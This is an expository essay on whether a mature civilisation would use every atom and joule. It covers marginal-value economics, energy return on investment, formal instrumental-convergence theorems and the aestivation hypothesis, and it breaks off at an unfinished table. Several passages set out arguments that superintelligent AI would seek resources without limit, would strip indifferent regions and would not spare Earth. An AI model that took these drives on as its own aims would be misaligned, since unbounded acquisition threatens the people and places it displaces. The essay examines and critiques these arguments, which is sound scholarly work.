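# Would a Mature Civilisation Leave Any Resources Unused?

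## What "using every atom and joule" could mean

In writing about the far future, a mature civilisation is one that has developed nearly all the technology physical law allows. Many arguments about such civilisations assume that they would use every atom and every joule within reach. We can call this the zero-spare claim. It tends to appear as a premise in arguments about something else, such as why the sky looks empty or what would become of the Earth, and writers who rely on it do not always explain what they mean by "use".

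The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the clearer statements of the idea of maturity in *The Future of Humanity* (2007). His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He described ways the conjecture could fail. For example, a capability might be consistent with physics but too hard to develop, however long anyone tried. He also noted that gaining a capability does not imply using it, so a civilisation able to take Jupiter apart would still need a reason to do it.

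### Where the claim comes from

The best-known reason comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who tried to work out what a capable goal-seeking machine would do, whatever its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that such systems will aim to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count towards expected utility. In economics, expected utility measures how well an agent's plans serve its goals by adding up the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability.

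Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had reached a similar view twenty years earlier. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected intelligent machines to work on an ever finer scale until "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". He thought competition would drive this, because the neighbours of any entity in space that fell behind would probably eat it and reorganise its matter and energy for their own ends. Omohundro's argument applies even to a single agent without neighbours, as long as it has a goal and can improve itself.

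Omohundro's sentence about joules and atoms is part of his account of efficiency, which limits what it can be used to prove. He distinguishes an efficiency drive, the tendency to get more out of the resources an agent already has, from an acquisition drive, the tendency to acquire more. The claim that a mature civilisation would leave nothing unused needs both drives, because an agent could waste nothing it owned while owning very little.

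Omohundro presented both drives as defaults, not laws. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) added that a system whose top-level goals contradict a drive need not follow it, though holding back has an economic cost. The size of that cost in any particular case is an open question.

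In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the fuller case for acquiring resources. He argued that an agent with mature technology can turn basic resources to almost any purpose, including faster thinking, backup systems, defences and more lives. A very wide range of final goals would therefore lead an unopposed superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human one) to seek resources without limit. The argument depends on the superintelligence being unopposed, and Bostrom says the reasoning is less clear when other powerful agents may be present.

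### The resource balance principle

The efficiency drive rests on a rule that Omohundro named the resource balance principle. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, described it as a universal principle by which self-improving systems come to allocate their physical and computational resources. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derived it for an audience of engineers, starting with two programs that share a fixed amount of storage. Each program runs faster with more space, but each extra unit of space helps less than the one before. The problem is how the owner should divide the space to minimise total running time.

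If one more unit would speed up the first program more than the second, the owner should move units from the second to the first until one more would speed up either program by the same amount. Omohundro compared the result to a piston between two gases, which slides until the pressures match.

Suppose the first program takes 400/s seconds when it has s units of space, the second takes 100/s seconds, and they have 30 units to share. An even split gives a total of about 33 seconds. Giving 20 units to the first and 10 to the second brings the total down to 30 seconds, and no other split does better. At that point, an extra unit would save about one second whichever program received it. In economics, a resource's marginal value is what one more unit of it would add to the owner's goals. Balance equalises marginal values, even when, as here, one program gets twice as much space as the other.

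The same reasoning works for any number of uses. Let an owner divide a total R among several uses, giving xᵢ to use i, and let Uᵢ(xᵢ) be the value that use i then produces. Where returns diminish, the textbook conditions for the best division are:

- Uᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every use that receives something
- Uᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every use that receives nothing
- λ × (R − Σxᵢ) = 0, with λ never below zero

The prime marks a marginal value, and λ is what one more unit of the resource would be worth to the owner overall. λ is also the opportunity cost of any unit already committed, meaning the value of the best alternative the owner gives up. The third condition, which bears most directly on the zero-spare claim, requires either λ or R − Σxᵢ to be zero. An owner who plans well therefore leaves part of a resource unassigned only if one more unit would be worth nothing.

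That result is strong but conditional. It takes R as given, so it covers how an owner should divide what it holds, not how much it should acquire. It assumes that units can be shifted between uses without loss. It also allows λ to be zero. When drawing the curve of running time against program size, Omohundro corrected "decreasing" to "non-increasing", and a non-increasing curve can have a flat stretch where extra space doesn't reduce running time. If every use of a resource has reached such a stretch, some of it can be left unused without loss.

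Omohundro counted deliberation among the activities that compete for resources, and he pointed out that at some point acting has higher expected utility than thinking further about how to act. A balanced system will therefore stop looking for a use for the last stray atoms once the search would use more resources than the atoms would provide. Taken literally, "every atom" is slightly too strong, even for an agent that follows the principle perfectly.

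At the Singularity Summit, Omohundro applied the rule to the human body, where a designer should enlarge the heart at the expense of the lungs as long as the heart gives the greater marginal gain. He also applied it to which memories a system should keep and which concepts should have short words. None of these cases requires every part to be in use all the time. A memory of a tiger is worth storing because it might one day save a life, even though it goes unused on most days.

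### Three senses of "used"

That memory is in use in one sense and idle in another, and "using" a star or planet is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a civilisation guards one star but otherwise leaves it alone, runs a collector around another star to power its computers, and keeps a tank of fusion fuel in case the collector fails.

The guarded star is *claimed*, meaning that someone controls it and nobody else can have it. The collector's light is *active*, meaning that someone is consuming it or working it now. The fuel is *allocated* because its owners have assigned it to a purpose, in this case emergency use. The civilisation has no fuel to spare, even though nobody is burning this fuel now.

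A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose a civilisation controls every star in its galaxy, has built collectors around a tenth of them, and keeps strangers away from the rest. "It uses every star" is true if "uses" means "claims", but false if it means "actively works". Whether it is true in the allocated sense depends on what plans, if any, the owners have for the other nine-tenths. A resource can also be actively used without being claimed, as when someone fishes an unregulated sea.

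Omohundro's arguments support the three senses unequally. The acquisition drive gives an agent a reason to claim and guard resources early, even a star it has no use for yet, partly because, as Omohundro noted, the first to arrive can prevent others from using them. The efficiency drive supports allocation, since a good reserve raises expected utility even while it sits idle. Neither drive shows that an agent would keep everything active at once, and some of Omohundro's own examples suggest otherwise. One is "energy encryption", which makes sense only for energy that the owner is holding in reserve. A weak system scrambles its store of starlight so that only it can recover the useful energy, and throws away the key if a stronger system seizes the store.

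Allocation is the hardest of the three to pin down, because an owner can call anything idle a reserve. If "keeping it from others" or "just in case" always counts as a purpose, then whatever anyone claims is automatically allocated, and the zero-spare claim is true by definition. The balance conditions suggest a stricter test, under which a unit is spare if the owner's plans would go no worse, by the owner's own standards, without it. A unit in storage can still count as allocated under this test, but guarding it is not enough to make it so.

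### Joules, atoms and the scale of the solar system

"Every joule" also needs a small correction, because energy is conserved and never used up. The Earth sends back to space very nearly as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun, in the form of waste heat, the low-temperature radiation that any user of energy must give off. Free energy does get used up. It is the part of energy, or of physical order generally, that can still do work or erase information, and some authors call it negentropy. The definition includes erasing information because, by Landauer's principle, which Omohundro cites, erasing one bit generates at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

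Omohundro counts free energy as one of four fundamental resources, along with space, time and matter. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) list the resources for computation as time, energy, entropy and free energy. Free energy is on both lists, and it is what most writers mean by a civilisation's joules. By this measure, the guarded star looks more wasteful than the fuel tank, because the star spends its free energy whether or not anyone captures it.

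The quantities at stake in the solar system are these, in round figures:

| Quantity | Approximate size | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Power output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | About 20 trillion times humanity's power use |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | About one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
| Humanity's present power use | 2 × 10¹³ W | About one part in 8,500 of the sunlight Earth intercepts |
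| Mass of all the planets | 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg | About 450 Earths, with Jupiter some 70% of the total |
| Mass of the Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | About 0.2% of the planets' mass |
| Mass of the Sun | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | About 750 times the planets' mass |

Almost all the Sun's light misses the planets and escapes into interstellar space. To catch it, a civilisation would need something like a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most or all of a star's light. The planets would be the obvious source of building material, though most of the solar system's matter is in the Sun. A mature civilisation could also reach far beyond the solar system. Bostrom describes self-reproducing probes that spread in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining regions permanently out of reach.

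### Why the answer matters

Different debates rely on different senses of "using", and the search for alien civilisations relies mostly on the active sense. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for the waste heat of civilisations that use as much energy as a star puts out. A civilisation that merely owned its stars, or kept most of its fuel in store, would emit little of this heat. If mature civilisations always run everything at full power, a dark and quiet galaxy is evidence that there are none nearby, but that evidence is weaker if they often run below full power.

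For people on Earth, the question is whether a far stronger power, if one ever arose alongside us, would leave the planet alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that superintelligences would not spare Earth even the sliver of sunlight that reaches it. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings, whatever else they are, "certainly constitute physical resources". The difference between using nearly everything and using everything would matter enormously to anyone living on what was left.

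The claim also affects how easily a future society could keep a wild planet or an old promise, or support people who produce nothing. If λ is close to zero, these choices displace almost nothing of value, so mild goodwill is enough to sustain them. If λ is high, each one displaces something that somebody else wanted, and its defenders will have to win the argument for it repeatedly.

### The questions to ask, in order

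The first question about any resource is whether its net yield is positive, meaning that the marginal value of one more unit exceeds the marginal cost of getting it. Bostrom expects the cost of reaching extraterrestrial resources to fall radically as technology matures, but he grants that agents without cheap means of acquisition may often do better to stay as they are. A resource that fails this test stays where it is, and the remaining questions do not arise.

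If it passes, timing still matters. An owner who can store a resource may get more from it later than now, in which case it will be allocated long before it is active. An observer who arrived in the meantime could easily conclude that the owner had chosen not to use it at all.

Waiting to use resources only makes sense, though, if nobody else can take them first, so the number of rivals matters. Under open access, where anyone may take a resource and nobody can reserve it, whoever waits may lose it. The opposite extreme is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with one top-level decision-maker that can head off threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. On his definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, and it could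 contain many different independent agents. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including a race to colonise space that burns up the resources the racers are competing for.

The questions about yield, timing and rivals are easiest to work through if we assume that one more unit is always worth something to somebody, so that λ never reaches zero. Whether this is true depends on the goals of whoever ends up holding the resources. The assumption could fail if their wants can be fully met, or if they want some things left alone.

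## When a resource is worth taking

An owner should keep taking a resource as long as the next unit is worth more than what is used up in getting it, and stop where marginal value equals marginal cost. For most goods, this rule leaves plenty behind. A family picking apples gets less out of the hundredth apple than the first, and the hundredth is higher in the tree. At some point the next apple isn't worth the climb, so the family stops picking while there is still fruit on the tree.

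The family spends effort to get apples, so having plenty of apples makes climbing less worthwhile. A civilisation that spends energy to collect energy has no such reason to stop. With a galaxy's worth of energy, it might place very little value on one more joule, but the joules it spends would lose value in the same proportion.

### Paying for joules with joules

Suppose that extracting E joules uses up c(E) joules, which leaves the owner N = E − c(E) to spend on other things. Let V(N) be the value of spending N joules well. The owner should choose the E that makes V(N) largest, which happens where

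V′(N) × (1 − c′(E)) = 0

Here V′(N) is the λ of the previous section, the value of one more joule to the owner. If λ is above zero, however slightly, dividing by it gives c′(E) = 1, so the owner should stop extracting when the next joule takes a whole joule to get. This stopping point doesn't depend on how strongly the owner wants energy, as long as more energy would still help to meet some want.

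Energy analysts describe a source by its energy return on investment (EROI), the energy it delivers divided by the energy people spend to get and deliver it. The share of gross output left for other purposes is (EROI − 1)/EROI, as Norway and Cavalié explain in *What Do EROIs Measure?* (2026). Take five deposits that each hold 100 units of energy and differ only in how many joules they return for each joule spent:

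| Joules returned per joule spent | Units spent to extract 100 | Net gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 189 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 239 |
| 1.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 248.1 |
| 0.9 | 111.1 | −11.1 | 237.0 |

An owner with a single unmet want should take four of these deposits and leave the one that returns 0.9. Most of the gain comes from the two richest. The deposit that returns 1.1 adds less than 4% to the total, and the owner has to spend almost 91 units to gain 9. That is still a gain, so the owner should take it even when they already have 239 units.

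Real returns span much of this range. According to *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014), conventional oil returned 100 joules for each joule used in 1930 but no more than about 20 by the 2010s, while tar sands returned between 2 and 4. The same work gives a possible exception to the break-even rule, since a process that returns less energy than it uses may still be worthwhile if it turns a less useful form of energy into a more useful one. Counting free energy instead of raw energy removes most of these exceptions.

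Some analysts set the threshold far above one. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) lists returns of 1 to 3 as enough for bare subsistence and 10 to 20 as enough for lasting abundance. Brandt (2017), in *How Does Energy Resource Depletion Affect Prosperity?*, found that the share of output free for discretionary purposes falls quickly once returns drop to about 5. These thresholds apply to the average return across all of a society's energy sources. A society relying entirely on the 1.1 deposit would have to extract eleven joules for each one it could spend elsewhere, but a society that already has the richest deposit would gain a little net energy by adding the 1.1 deposit. The energy researcher Gail Tverberg, quoted in Greentech Media's *Examining the Limits of Energy Return on Investment*, similarly wanted more attention to "the total quantity of net energy produced".

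The break-even point also depends on counting the energy correctly. Suppose a deposit produces 100 units of energy, burns 60 to run its own pumps, and needs 10 more from outside. The owner puts in 10 and receives 40, a gain of 30. One common formula adds the 60 to the investment and gives a return of 40/70, or 0.57, which looks like a loss. Norway and Cavalié argue that a formula measures the surplus from a source only if it leaves this self-consumption out of the investment. The return is then 40/10, or 4. Their method is the right one for deciding whether to take a deposit.

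The argument for taking everything is weaker for atoms than for energy, unless the atoms can serve as fuel. An owner who uses energy to collect iron is back in the position of the family with the apples, because each extra tonne is worth less once iron is plentiful, while the energy used to fetch it is worth as much as before.

### Machines, time and the queue

Extraction takes more than energy. Suppose the owner has one machine, which needs a year to work through each deposit. The owner should then take a deposit now only if

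λ × (net energy gained) ≥ μ × (machine time used)

where μ is the value of a machine-year in its best other use. While the deposit that returns 10 is still untouched, a machine-year could bring in 90 units, so spending it on the 1.1 deposit to gain 9 would be a mistake. By the fourth year the richer deposits are empty, the machine has nothing better to do, and the poor deposit passes the test. It had to wait for its turn, but it was never exempt.

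More machines would shorten the wait, but the energy needed to build and maintain them can make a deposit not worth extracting. If the machine needs 20 units a year that the table left out, the deposit with a listed return of 1.1 returns only about 0.9, and waiting won't change that unless the technology improves.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, described the same stopping point in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. The rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth. Shulman considered what would happen if people kept building solar panels, machines and computers there "until you can no longer do it at an affordable enough price". On Earth, the limit may be the planet's ability to radiate waste heat. A fuel deposit with an excellent return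 could then go unused because burning it would overheat the surface, while industry expanded in space.

The oil industry already knows of far more oil than it plans to produce. *Every last drop* (Latham, Marnell and Dixon, 2025) puts the oil in the world's conventional fields, excluding most of the United States, at over 8 trillion barrels. Companies have produced 15% of it and plan to produce another 14%. If every field matched the best performers among similar fields, the total would rise from 29% to 41%, adding more than a trillion barrels with methods already in use somewhere. Undeveloped fields also hold almost 2 trillion barrels, of which barely a tenth looks commercially viable. Latham and colleagues report that producing fields offer more opportunities than there is capital to pursue.

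Little of this oil has been left in the ground to conserve it. Judging by the figures for tar sands, much of it would probably return more energy than it took to extract, but too little money to justify the labour, equipment and capital. Extraction methods can improve in the meantime. In August 2026, the trade magazine Offshore reported that Norway's regulator hopes chemical and carbon dioxide injection will allow production from discoveries that have so far been uneconomic.

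A resource that has to wait its turn may never be taken. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate reports that Norwegian fields recover about 50% of their oil on average, and warns that the chance to recover more will disappear as companies remove the platforms and pipelines. In the Barents Sea, where a single plant handles all gas exports and is at capacity, more export capacity could bring production forward by up to 20 or 30 years. Without it, the Directorate expects that large amounts may stay in the ground. A mature civilisation could similarly lose deposits if they decayed or moved out of reach while its machines were busy elsewhere.

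### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's reasoning about resources into theorems. They divide a universe into n regions, each in some state sᵢ. At each time step, a single agent shares out its pool of resources among the regions, keeping some back if it likes, and takes one action in each region. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the state of its region, and it can use up or produce resources. At the end, the agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a separate value for each region:

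U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Out of all the plans its resources allow, the agent follows one with the highest possible score.

The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in. An action is *null* if it produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every step gives back the resources it used and at least one step yields something extra. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. The paper's example of an action that gives back what it used is making solar panels, which takes energy at first and recovers it later. Because every step must give back what it used, the panels strictly qualify as a cheap lunch only if one time step is long enough to cover both building them and recovering the energy. On that reading, a deposit that returns 1.1 joules per joule used is a cheap lunch, but one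 that returns 0.9 is not.

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i and has an optimal plan b that leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there. In symbols, if Uᵢ is constant and U(b) = max U, then

some plan b* with U(b*) = max U takes a non-null action in region i

To prove it, Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with an optimal plan that produces nothing in region i, and replace what the plan does there with the cheap lunch. The agent always has at least as many resources as before, and its score stays the same because it doesn't care about the region, so the new plan is also optimal. But the old plan is still optimal, so the theorem shows only that the agent may interfere with the region, and gives no reason to expect that it will. The same is true for any free lunch, because a free lunch is compatible with every plan.

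For Theorem 2, the extra resources have to be good for something. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without anything from region i. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs to carry out a better plan b in the other regions. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

U(b) > u

then every optimal plan takes a non-null action in region i. Any plan that gets nothing from region i can score at most u elsewhere, and the region itself contributes the same amount whatever happens to it.

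Theorem 3 extends this to agents that do care about the region. Let Δuᵢ be the most that its state can matter to the score, max |Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s′)|. Under the other conditions of Theorem 2, if

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

then every optimal plan still takes a non-null action there. The gain has to exceed Δuᵢ, but it consists only of what the region's own resources make possible elsewhere. If a region is small and its resources would add little, a modest degree of concern may be enough to block the theorem.

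These results match the rule for joules. A cheap lunch corresponds to a return above one, and U(b) > u corresponds to a λ above zero. The authors therefore reject the argument that an agent will leave a region alone because there is far more energy elsewhere. The agent can take both, so anyone arguing that it would spare the region has to show that stripping it would use up more than it yields.

Theorems 2 and 3 don't show that an agent would use every atom, because a single non-null action, such as removing one shovelful from a planet, would satisfy them. We can get closer to the zero-spare claim by drawing the regions as small as single deposits. Every optimal plan then taps each deposit that would raise the best achievable score. It need not tap a deposit that only duplicates what the agent can already get elsewhere; that is, λ can be zero.

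### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a toy universe in which the agent strips a region almost completely. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains either a bit (0 or 1), which stands for ordered matter, or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's 1s multiplied by a weight wᵢ.

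Suppose the agent gives region h a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight. If the other regions contain at least m zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits in h, or all but one. For example, suppose each region is a row of four cells and the only other region starts as 0000. The agent burns the four bits in h and uses the energy to flip all four zeros, so h ends as XXXX and the other region as 1111. If the agent spared one bit in h, it would be one unit of energy short of flipping all four zeros.

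The phrase "all but one" covers cases where, for example, there is a fifth zero in a third region and the agent has enough energy to flip only four. The agent can burn the fifth zero for energy instead of burning the last bit in h, and finish with the same score.

If the agent does care about h, meaning h has a weight above zero, it still changes the zeros there. Whenever two remain, it can burn one and use the energy to flip the other to a 1, so at most one zero survives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent doesn't leave region h alone, whatever its values are. The exception is when h starts out as all 1s and has the highest weight of any region. The agent then leaves it unchanged, because burning any of its bits would lose more than the energy could gain elsewhere.

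Burning a bit takes no energy in this universe, so the example doesn't cover poor deposits. If burning eleven bits took ten units of energy, the return would be 1.1. The agent would still strip region h if it had a little energy to start with and enough zeros to flip elsewhere, but it would turn eleven ordered bits into disorder for every bit it set to 1. This also affects what "using every atom" can mean, because region h ends up full of Xs, which the agent has used once and can never use again.

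### Testing the assumptions

The model has only one agent. It can include others only as part of the environment, on the assumption that the agent can predict how they will react. If a region's inhabitants can fight back, or would be worth more as trading partners, the agent gains less by taking the region than its raw resources are worth, and perhaps nothing.

The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 require only that, under the scoring rule, the state of region i makes no difference to the total, so they don't depend on adding up value region by region. A sum of regional values can't represent a goal such as keeping one wild planet somewhere, because the value of each planet then depends on what has happened to the others. An owner with that goal and a million planets could strip all but one.

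Scoring only the final state has larger consequences, because it makes the agent indifferent to how long it takes to reach that state and how it gets there. The agent loses nothing by leaving a poor deposit until later, and keeping a promise has no value to it unless doing so changes the final state. Leftover resources don't add to the score, so a reserve has no value once the agent has stopped acting. The model therefore can't represent an owner who expects to continue indefinitely and would want to keep something in reserve at every point.

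The agent also finds the best plan without effort, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge no real system could do. They argue that if a perfect maximiser would find some way to strip a region, a powerful but imperfect system would probably do so too, provided it could work out how. Their argument is reasonable for a rich region but less so for the last stray atoms, which may not be worth the effort of finding a way to take them.

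Critics have questioned how much we can learn about real agents from the theorems. The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks results that rest on such specific rules about regions and resources can give only limited support to a claim about agents in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used a more general kind of decision problem and found some truth in the idea that most goals favour gaining power, but showed that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but not novel, since nobody expected an agent that cares nothing for a region to treat it well. Somebody also has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and its designers could give region h a high one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad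 (2026) points out that money would serve many of his goals, but that he still wouldn't rob a bank because he has other goals too.

The theorems are still correct given their conditions. The dispute is over how often a real owner would be indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to a region. A civilisation with many different wants might care about almost everything, though caring about a place can also be a reason to rebuild it.

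### What the rule leaves behind

Even an owner who cares only about output will leave some matter where it is, because it is too thinly spread to be worth collecting. Interstellar gas in our part of the galaxy averages roughly one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, so a cubic kilometre of it weighs less than two billionths of a gram. Fusing all that hydrogen into helium would release about a thousand joules, which a kettle uses in half a second. A collector that needs more energy than this to sweep up a cubic kilometre of gas uses more than it gains.

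The obstacle to using a dispersed resource is mostly the distance between its atoms, because separating a mixture takes little energy in principle. The least work needed to extract one atom is about kT ln(1/x), where x is the fraction of atoms that are of the right kind. At room temperature, for one atom in a billion, that is about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and fusing a hydrogen atom releases more than ten million times as much. Better engineering can therefore make a lot of poor material usable, and a resource too dispersed for us may not be too dispersed for a mature civilisation. Some losses will remain. Oil & Gas Journal's *Recovery factors leave vast target for EOR technologies* describes complete recovery as physically impossible even for ordinary oil fields, and sets 70% as a long-term goal for conventional oil.

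The marginal rule also determines how much waste heat is left unused. Suppose a computer gives off heat at 300 kelvin, close to room temperature. An engine that takes in this heat and releases the remainder at 150 kelvin could turn up to half of it into useful work. But a surface at half the temperature radiates only a sixteenth as much per square metre, so radiating the remaining half takes eight times the original area. Lowering the release temperature to 75 kelvin would convert at most another quarter of the original heat into work, and would take 64 times the original area. At some point, another square metre of radiator would take more resources than the extra work is worth, and the owner lets the heat go. No engine can get work from heat that is already at the temperature of its surroundings.

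Resources can also look unused because their owners are holding them in reserve. Power grids hold a great deal of capacity this way. The Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) found that average demand on US power systems is 53% of peak demand, ranging from 43% to 61% across systems. Brattle's *The Untapped Grid* (2026) puts the share of capacity in use over the year at less than half. The two figures are consistent because grid operators also keep a margin of capacity above the highest peak they expect. With a margin of 15%, for example, average demand at 53% of the peak would use about 46% of capacity.

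Grid planners use a version of the marginal rule to decide how much reserve to hold. Power Magazine, reporting on a January 2026 assessment of North American grids, describes a common threshold of one day of supply shortage in ten years. A plant needed only on that day would sit idle for the rest of the ten years. By accepting the shortage, planners in effect judge that preventing it isn't worth ten years' upkeep of another plant. The reserve capacity needed to meet that threshold is allocated in the sense of the previous section, since the owners' plans would go worse without it.

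The plants may be indispensable, but they don't need to sit idle for as many hours as they do. Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study* reports that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand, equal to 10% of the national peak, if the new users accepted an average annual curtailment of 0.25%. A careful owner would fill idle hours with work that can stop at short notice. This sacrifices no future capacity, because an unused hour can't be saved for later, but any fuel burned is no longer available as a reserve.

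## Spending now or storing for later

Fuel can be stored, so a civilisation that has taken everything worth taking still has to decide when to use it. A joule may be far more useful at one date than at another. If the best date is far off, an efficient civilisation could keep most of its energy in storage for many times the present age of the universe, with all of it already claimed and allocated.

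The best-known argument for such a long delay comes from the physics of computing, and it starts from the cost of erasing information.

### The price of erasing a bit

To erase a bit of unknown value, a machine sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, which turns two possible states into one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, and under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy never falls. The bit loses k ln 2 of entropy, so entropy elsewhere must rise by at least that much. If the entropy leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature T, the heat must be at least kT ln 2. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this limit, known as Landauer's principle, in 1961.

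The limit is proportional to temperature. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives a value of 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 2.7 kelvin, about a hundredth of the value at room temperature. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, is now at 2.7 kelvin. Refrigerating the computer doesn't get round the limit, because the relevant temperature is the one at which the owner finally gets rid of the heat. Today's logic gates use roughly half a million times the room-temperature limit, if we count the fuel burned to make their electricity.

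A computer can avoid most erasures. It can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to its starting state, as Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory for new work, so a civilisation that computes for long enough will use up any finite store of free energy.

### The aestivation hypothesis

The background radiation cools as the universe expands, so a joule will pay for more erasures in the future than it does now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that mature civilisations might therefore gather their resources and then lie dormant until the universe is much colder. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. They proposed it as an explanation for why we see no aliens, and it rests on six assumptions:

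1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than ours.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their internal coordination problems, so that each acts more or less as a singleton.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some of them choose to aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

An owner who is only deciding whether to store energy needs to assume only reach, coordination and secure borders. The other assumptions are needed to explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

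The cooling will eventually end. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, every observer has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach them, and this horizon emits extremely faint radiation. Sandberg and colleagues put its temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The background will fall to that level in about 1.4 trillion years, and waiting longer gains nothing. Today's background is about 10³⁰ times hotter, so a joule used then could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could now. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could power today.

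Without such a floor, waiting a little longer would always be better, so a patient owner would never spend anything. The sensible time to start spending may also come well before the background reaches the floor. At about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the background will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main source of memory errors, so further cooling does little to reduce them. An owner who started then would still gain a factor of about 270 million, though this is far less than 10³⁰.

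The owner would also have to use the energy slowly, because a computer heats itself as it runs. With a fixed energy store and radiating surface, the total number of erasures rises as the fourth root of the slowdown, so running 10,000 times more slowly allows ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues describe a computer the size of a galaxy supercluster that runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin for more than 10⁴⁴ years on the output of one large power station. At the final temperature, a computer would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to cool. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, repeats the case for waiting but treats it as an upper bound, since reliable hardware may be impossible at such temperatures.

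### One bit for one bit

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that aliens don't need to wait for the universe to cool. Landauer's limit gives the energy needed to erase a bit only when the entropy goes into surroundings at temperature T. The more basic requirement is negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature.

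In their reading, the case for aestivation assumes a peculiar kind of energy store, one that can supply a great deal of work but can't absorb any appreciable entropy. With a store like that, all the disorder from erased bits has to go into the sky, and the sky's temperature sets the price. But the real universe is full of things that can absorb entropy. Suppose an owner has a hot body and a cold one. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and pushes their entropy into the colder body, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

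(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is the most they could have with the same total energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula, because nothing has gone into the sky.

An owner can make early erasures of this kind without losing the later bonus. Each one adds k ln 2 to the entropy of the store. That reduces the work the store could eventually do against a sky at some final temperature T_f by kT_f ln 2, which is exactly the work one erasure will require then. An early erasure therefore replaces one late erasure, however cold the future becomes. But the owner must not let heat escape into today's warm sky, since it can't get that heat back.

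Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation gains from waiting only if it controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to keep that matter from wasting free energy, and the matter has run down internally to a single temperature. Even then, the civilisation could build a large insulated box, trap some background radiation inside, and use the box as one more cold body. It would have to start waiting only when it had no matter left to build more boxes.

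### Greedy and patient owners

After a store has run down to a uniform temperature T_R, the only thing left to exploit is the difference between it and the colder sky. An engine that takes heat from the store turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of it into work, where T is the temperature of the sky. T_R falls as the store loses heat. Adding up the work until the two temperatures match, and dividing by kT ln 2, Bennett and colleagues find that the owner can erase

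N(T, T_R) = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits, where C is the store's heat capacity, which they assume is constant.

They compare two strategies. A greedy owner runs the engine at once and then again every time the sky cools a little. A patient owner runs it once, when the sky has reached its lowest temperature. Take a store at 300 kelvin and a sky that cools from 3 kelvin to 0.03 kelvin, which should take the real background something like 80 billion years. In units of C/(k ln 2), the results are:

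| Plan | Bits erased |
|---|---|
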